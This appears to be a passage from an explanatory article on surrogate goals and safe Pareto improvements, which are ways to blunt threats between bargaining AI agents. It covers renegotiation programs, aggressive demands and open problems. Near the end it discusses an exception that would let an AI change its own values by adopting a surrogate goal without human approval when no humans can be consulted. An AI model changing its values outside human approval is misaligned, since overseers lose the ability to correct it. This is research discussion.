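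Participation independence may not be strict enough. A company that installs a surrogate goal and then decides to refuse everyone satisfies it, because the company treats threateners the same whether or not they take part. But the company would have chosen to pay if it had known beforehand that no threatener would use the substitute, so it violates the stricter condition from the discussion of source code, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence. In his example, an agent demands 60% of a pie from everyone but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side wouldn't take part.

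Kovarik, whom DiGiovanni cites on this point, objects that agents can't easily act as if they had never heard of safe Pareto improvements. Their owners may start choosing more aggressive representatives, perhaps without realizing it, because conflict has become less harmful. Even if nobody intends this, aggressive representatives may do better and become more common. Kovarik also expects that agents who deal with each other repeatedly will sometimes turn down a good improvement in the hope of a better one later.

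Oesterheld replied that the problem is manageable in some isolated disputes. For example, two parties could each send a lawyer and agree to pay the lawyers as if a harmless clash were a costly one. The lawyers would then have a reason to ignore a client who urged them never to give in. The clients might still be tempted to hire more aggressive lawyers, though Oesterheld doubts they could easily identify them.

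### Staying out, or insisting on a different improvement

Others may bargain harder against an agent that takes part, and agents that are all willing to take part may each insist on a different improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues study both problems using programs that can read each other's code. Each renegotiation program contains an ordinary program. If the ordinary programs would produce a wasteful outcome and both sides propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, each acts as its ordinary program would. If a player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, it never expects to do worse by adding this option.

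Programs with rival proposals can each name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one, and a rule then chooses from the outcomes in both sets. Suppose two people are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each insists on their favorite, they don't meet and both get 0. Either can safely add the third slot to their set without rewarding stubbornness, because a person who holds out gets no more from that slot than they would have by accepting the other's favorite.

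Under similar assumptions about what the players believe, this method guarantees each player at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. This minimum is 1 each in the meeting example, and −4 for the target and 0 for the threatener in the worked example. After a refusal, the target might destroy 4 units of its own instead of suffering the punishment. The target would then be no better off than if it had paid, and the threatener no better off than if it had made no threat. This protects the target less than a surrogate goal would, because the target still loses 4 units when it refuses.

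It also spares the threatener any loss when a threat is refused, so the threatener again has little to lose by trying. DiGiovanni acknowledges a related flaw in the 2024 method, which offers the fallback outcome even to opponents that bargain more aggressively because of that offer. He thinks the method should make the offer only to opponents that don't do this, but he hasn't yet confirmed that the change works.

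The results also assume that the players commit at the same time. And if agents can't check each other's programs precisely and rely on a cruder test, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all, an agent that doesn't use them might demand more from those that do.

### How the option could be lost

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements, but he worries that earlier decisions could prevent this, such as making other commitments first. If an AI already cares about the surrogate goal when it decides what to demand, it has a reason to be cautious, because it would mind if a threat against that goal were carried out. If a company sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal afterwards, it can demand more, because the AI would mind the threat being carried out but the company would not. Others might then refuse to direct their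 threats at the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

Safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from developing goals they didn't intend. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting an AI adopt one when it can't consult humans, and he thinks this exception would add very little risk.

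The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when users ask for such commitments. It also hopes to use AI systems to help with the open theoretical questions. So far, its researchers have found that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks.
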